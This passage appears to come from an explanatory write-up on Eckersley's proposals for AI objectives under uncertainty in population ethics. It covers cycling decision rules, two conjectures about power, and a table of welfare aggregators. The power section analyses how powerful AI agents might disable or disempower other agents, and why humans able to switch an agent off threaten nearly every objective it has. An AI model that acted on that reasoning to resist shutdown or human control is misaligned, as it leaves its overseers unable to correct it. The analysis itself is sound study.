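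An agent meets the bound exactly if it gives a 25% probability to each of the four complete rankings that violate only one step of the cycle. Each step then has a 75% chance of being an improvement. If the agent considers one move at a time and makes any move that is probably an improvement, it will go from A to B to C to D and back to A. The decision rule is at fault, because the agent's probabilities are consistent. Eckersley suggests rules that compare all the options at once. Under one, the agent samples from the options that are sufficiently likely to be best. Under the other, it chooses the option most likely to be best if that option leads by some margin, and otherwise asks for supervision. When all four outcomes are available, each has a 25% chance of being best, so an agent using the second rule would ask for supervision.

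If an agent maximizes the probability-weighted average of the possible scores, it again has one score for every outcome and is certain to violate one of the conditions, which is the problem that uncertainty was meant to solve. Averaging over several critical levels, for example, just gives another single level. So Eckersley's proposal helps only if the agent's decision rule keeps the different rankings separate until it acts.

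### Two conjectures about power

Eckersley ends by offering two conjectures, without proof, that connect uncertain objectives with the fear that almost any fixed goal gives a powerful AI agent reasons to remove other agents' ability to interfere.

- The totalitarian convergence conjecture: powerful agents whose objectives are mathematically certain, open-ended and always increasing will, in all or almost all cases, try to disable or disempower other agents.
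- The pluralistic non-convergence conjecture: powerful agents with mathematically uncertain objectives will do so only if the other agents are a probable threat to a wide range of objectives.

The motivation is partly historical. Totalitarian politics has often rested on moral certainty, and people who doubt that they know best are more willing to tolerate others. The analogy has some force, but the second conjecture seems doubtful because of its own exception. People who can switch an agent off are a probable threat to nearly every objective it might have, because an agent that is off can't pursue any of them. An agent unsure whether to follow the total view or a critical level of 3 would have more influence over the population if nobody could stop it, whichever view it followed. Doubt about population ethics therefore gives an agent little reason to accept human control, though doubt about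 what people want may give it more, provided it expects people to correct its mistakes.

### Which conditions each aggregator violates

The table covers the four-condition theorem and three further conditions: Non-Sadism, Minimal Non-Extreme Priority and existence independence. An entry that includes "undecided" means that the aggregator leaves two outcomes non-comparable, although the condition requires one to be at least as good as the other.

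| Aggregator | Of the four conditions | Of the three further conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Quality | none |
| Critical level above zero | Dominance Addition | Non-Sadism |
| Average | Dominance Addition | Non-Sadism, existence independence |
| Number-dampened, with a ceiling | Dominance Addition | Non-Sadism, existence independence |
| Restricted critical-level | Dominance Addition | Non-Sadism, existence independence |
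| Rank-discounted | Dominance Addition | all three |
| Worst-off | Dominance Addition | Non-Extreme Priority, existence independence |
| Log-sum, with welfare in place of power | Dominance Addition | Non-Sadism |
| Range 0 to 4, as a ranking | Quality (undecided) | Non-Sadism (undecided) |
| Range 0 to 4, cautious penalty | Dominance Addition | Non-Sadism |
| Range 0 to 4, permissive penalty | Quality, and Dominance Addition if the population has shrunk | Non-Sadism if the population has shrunk |
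| Any net penalty cut off at zero | those its aggregator violates, and Egalitarian Dominance among improvements | those its aggregator violates |
| Loss-only penalty, fixed list | Egalitarian Dominance, Inequality Aversion | Non-Extreme Priority |
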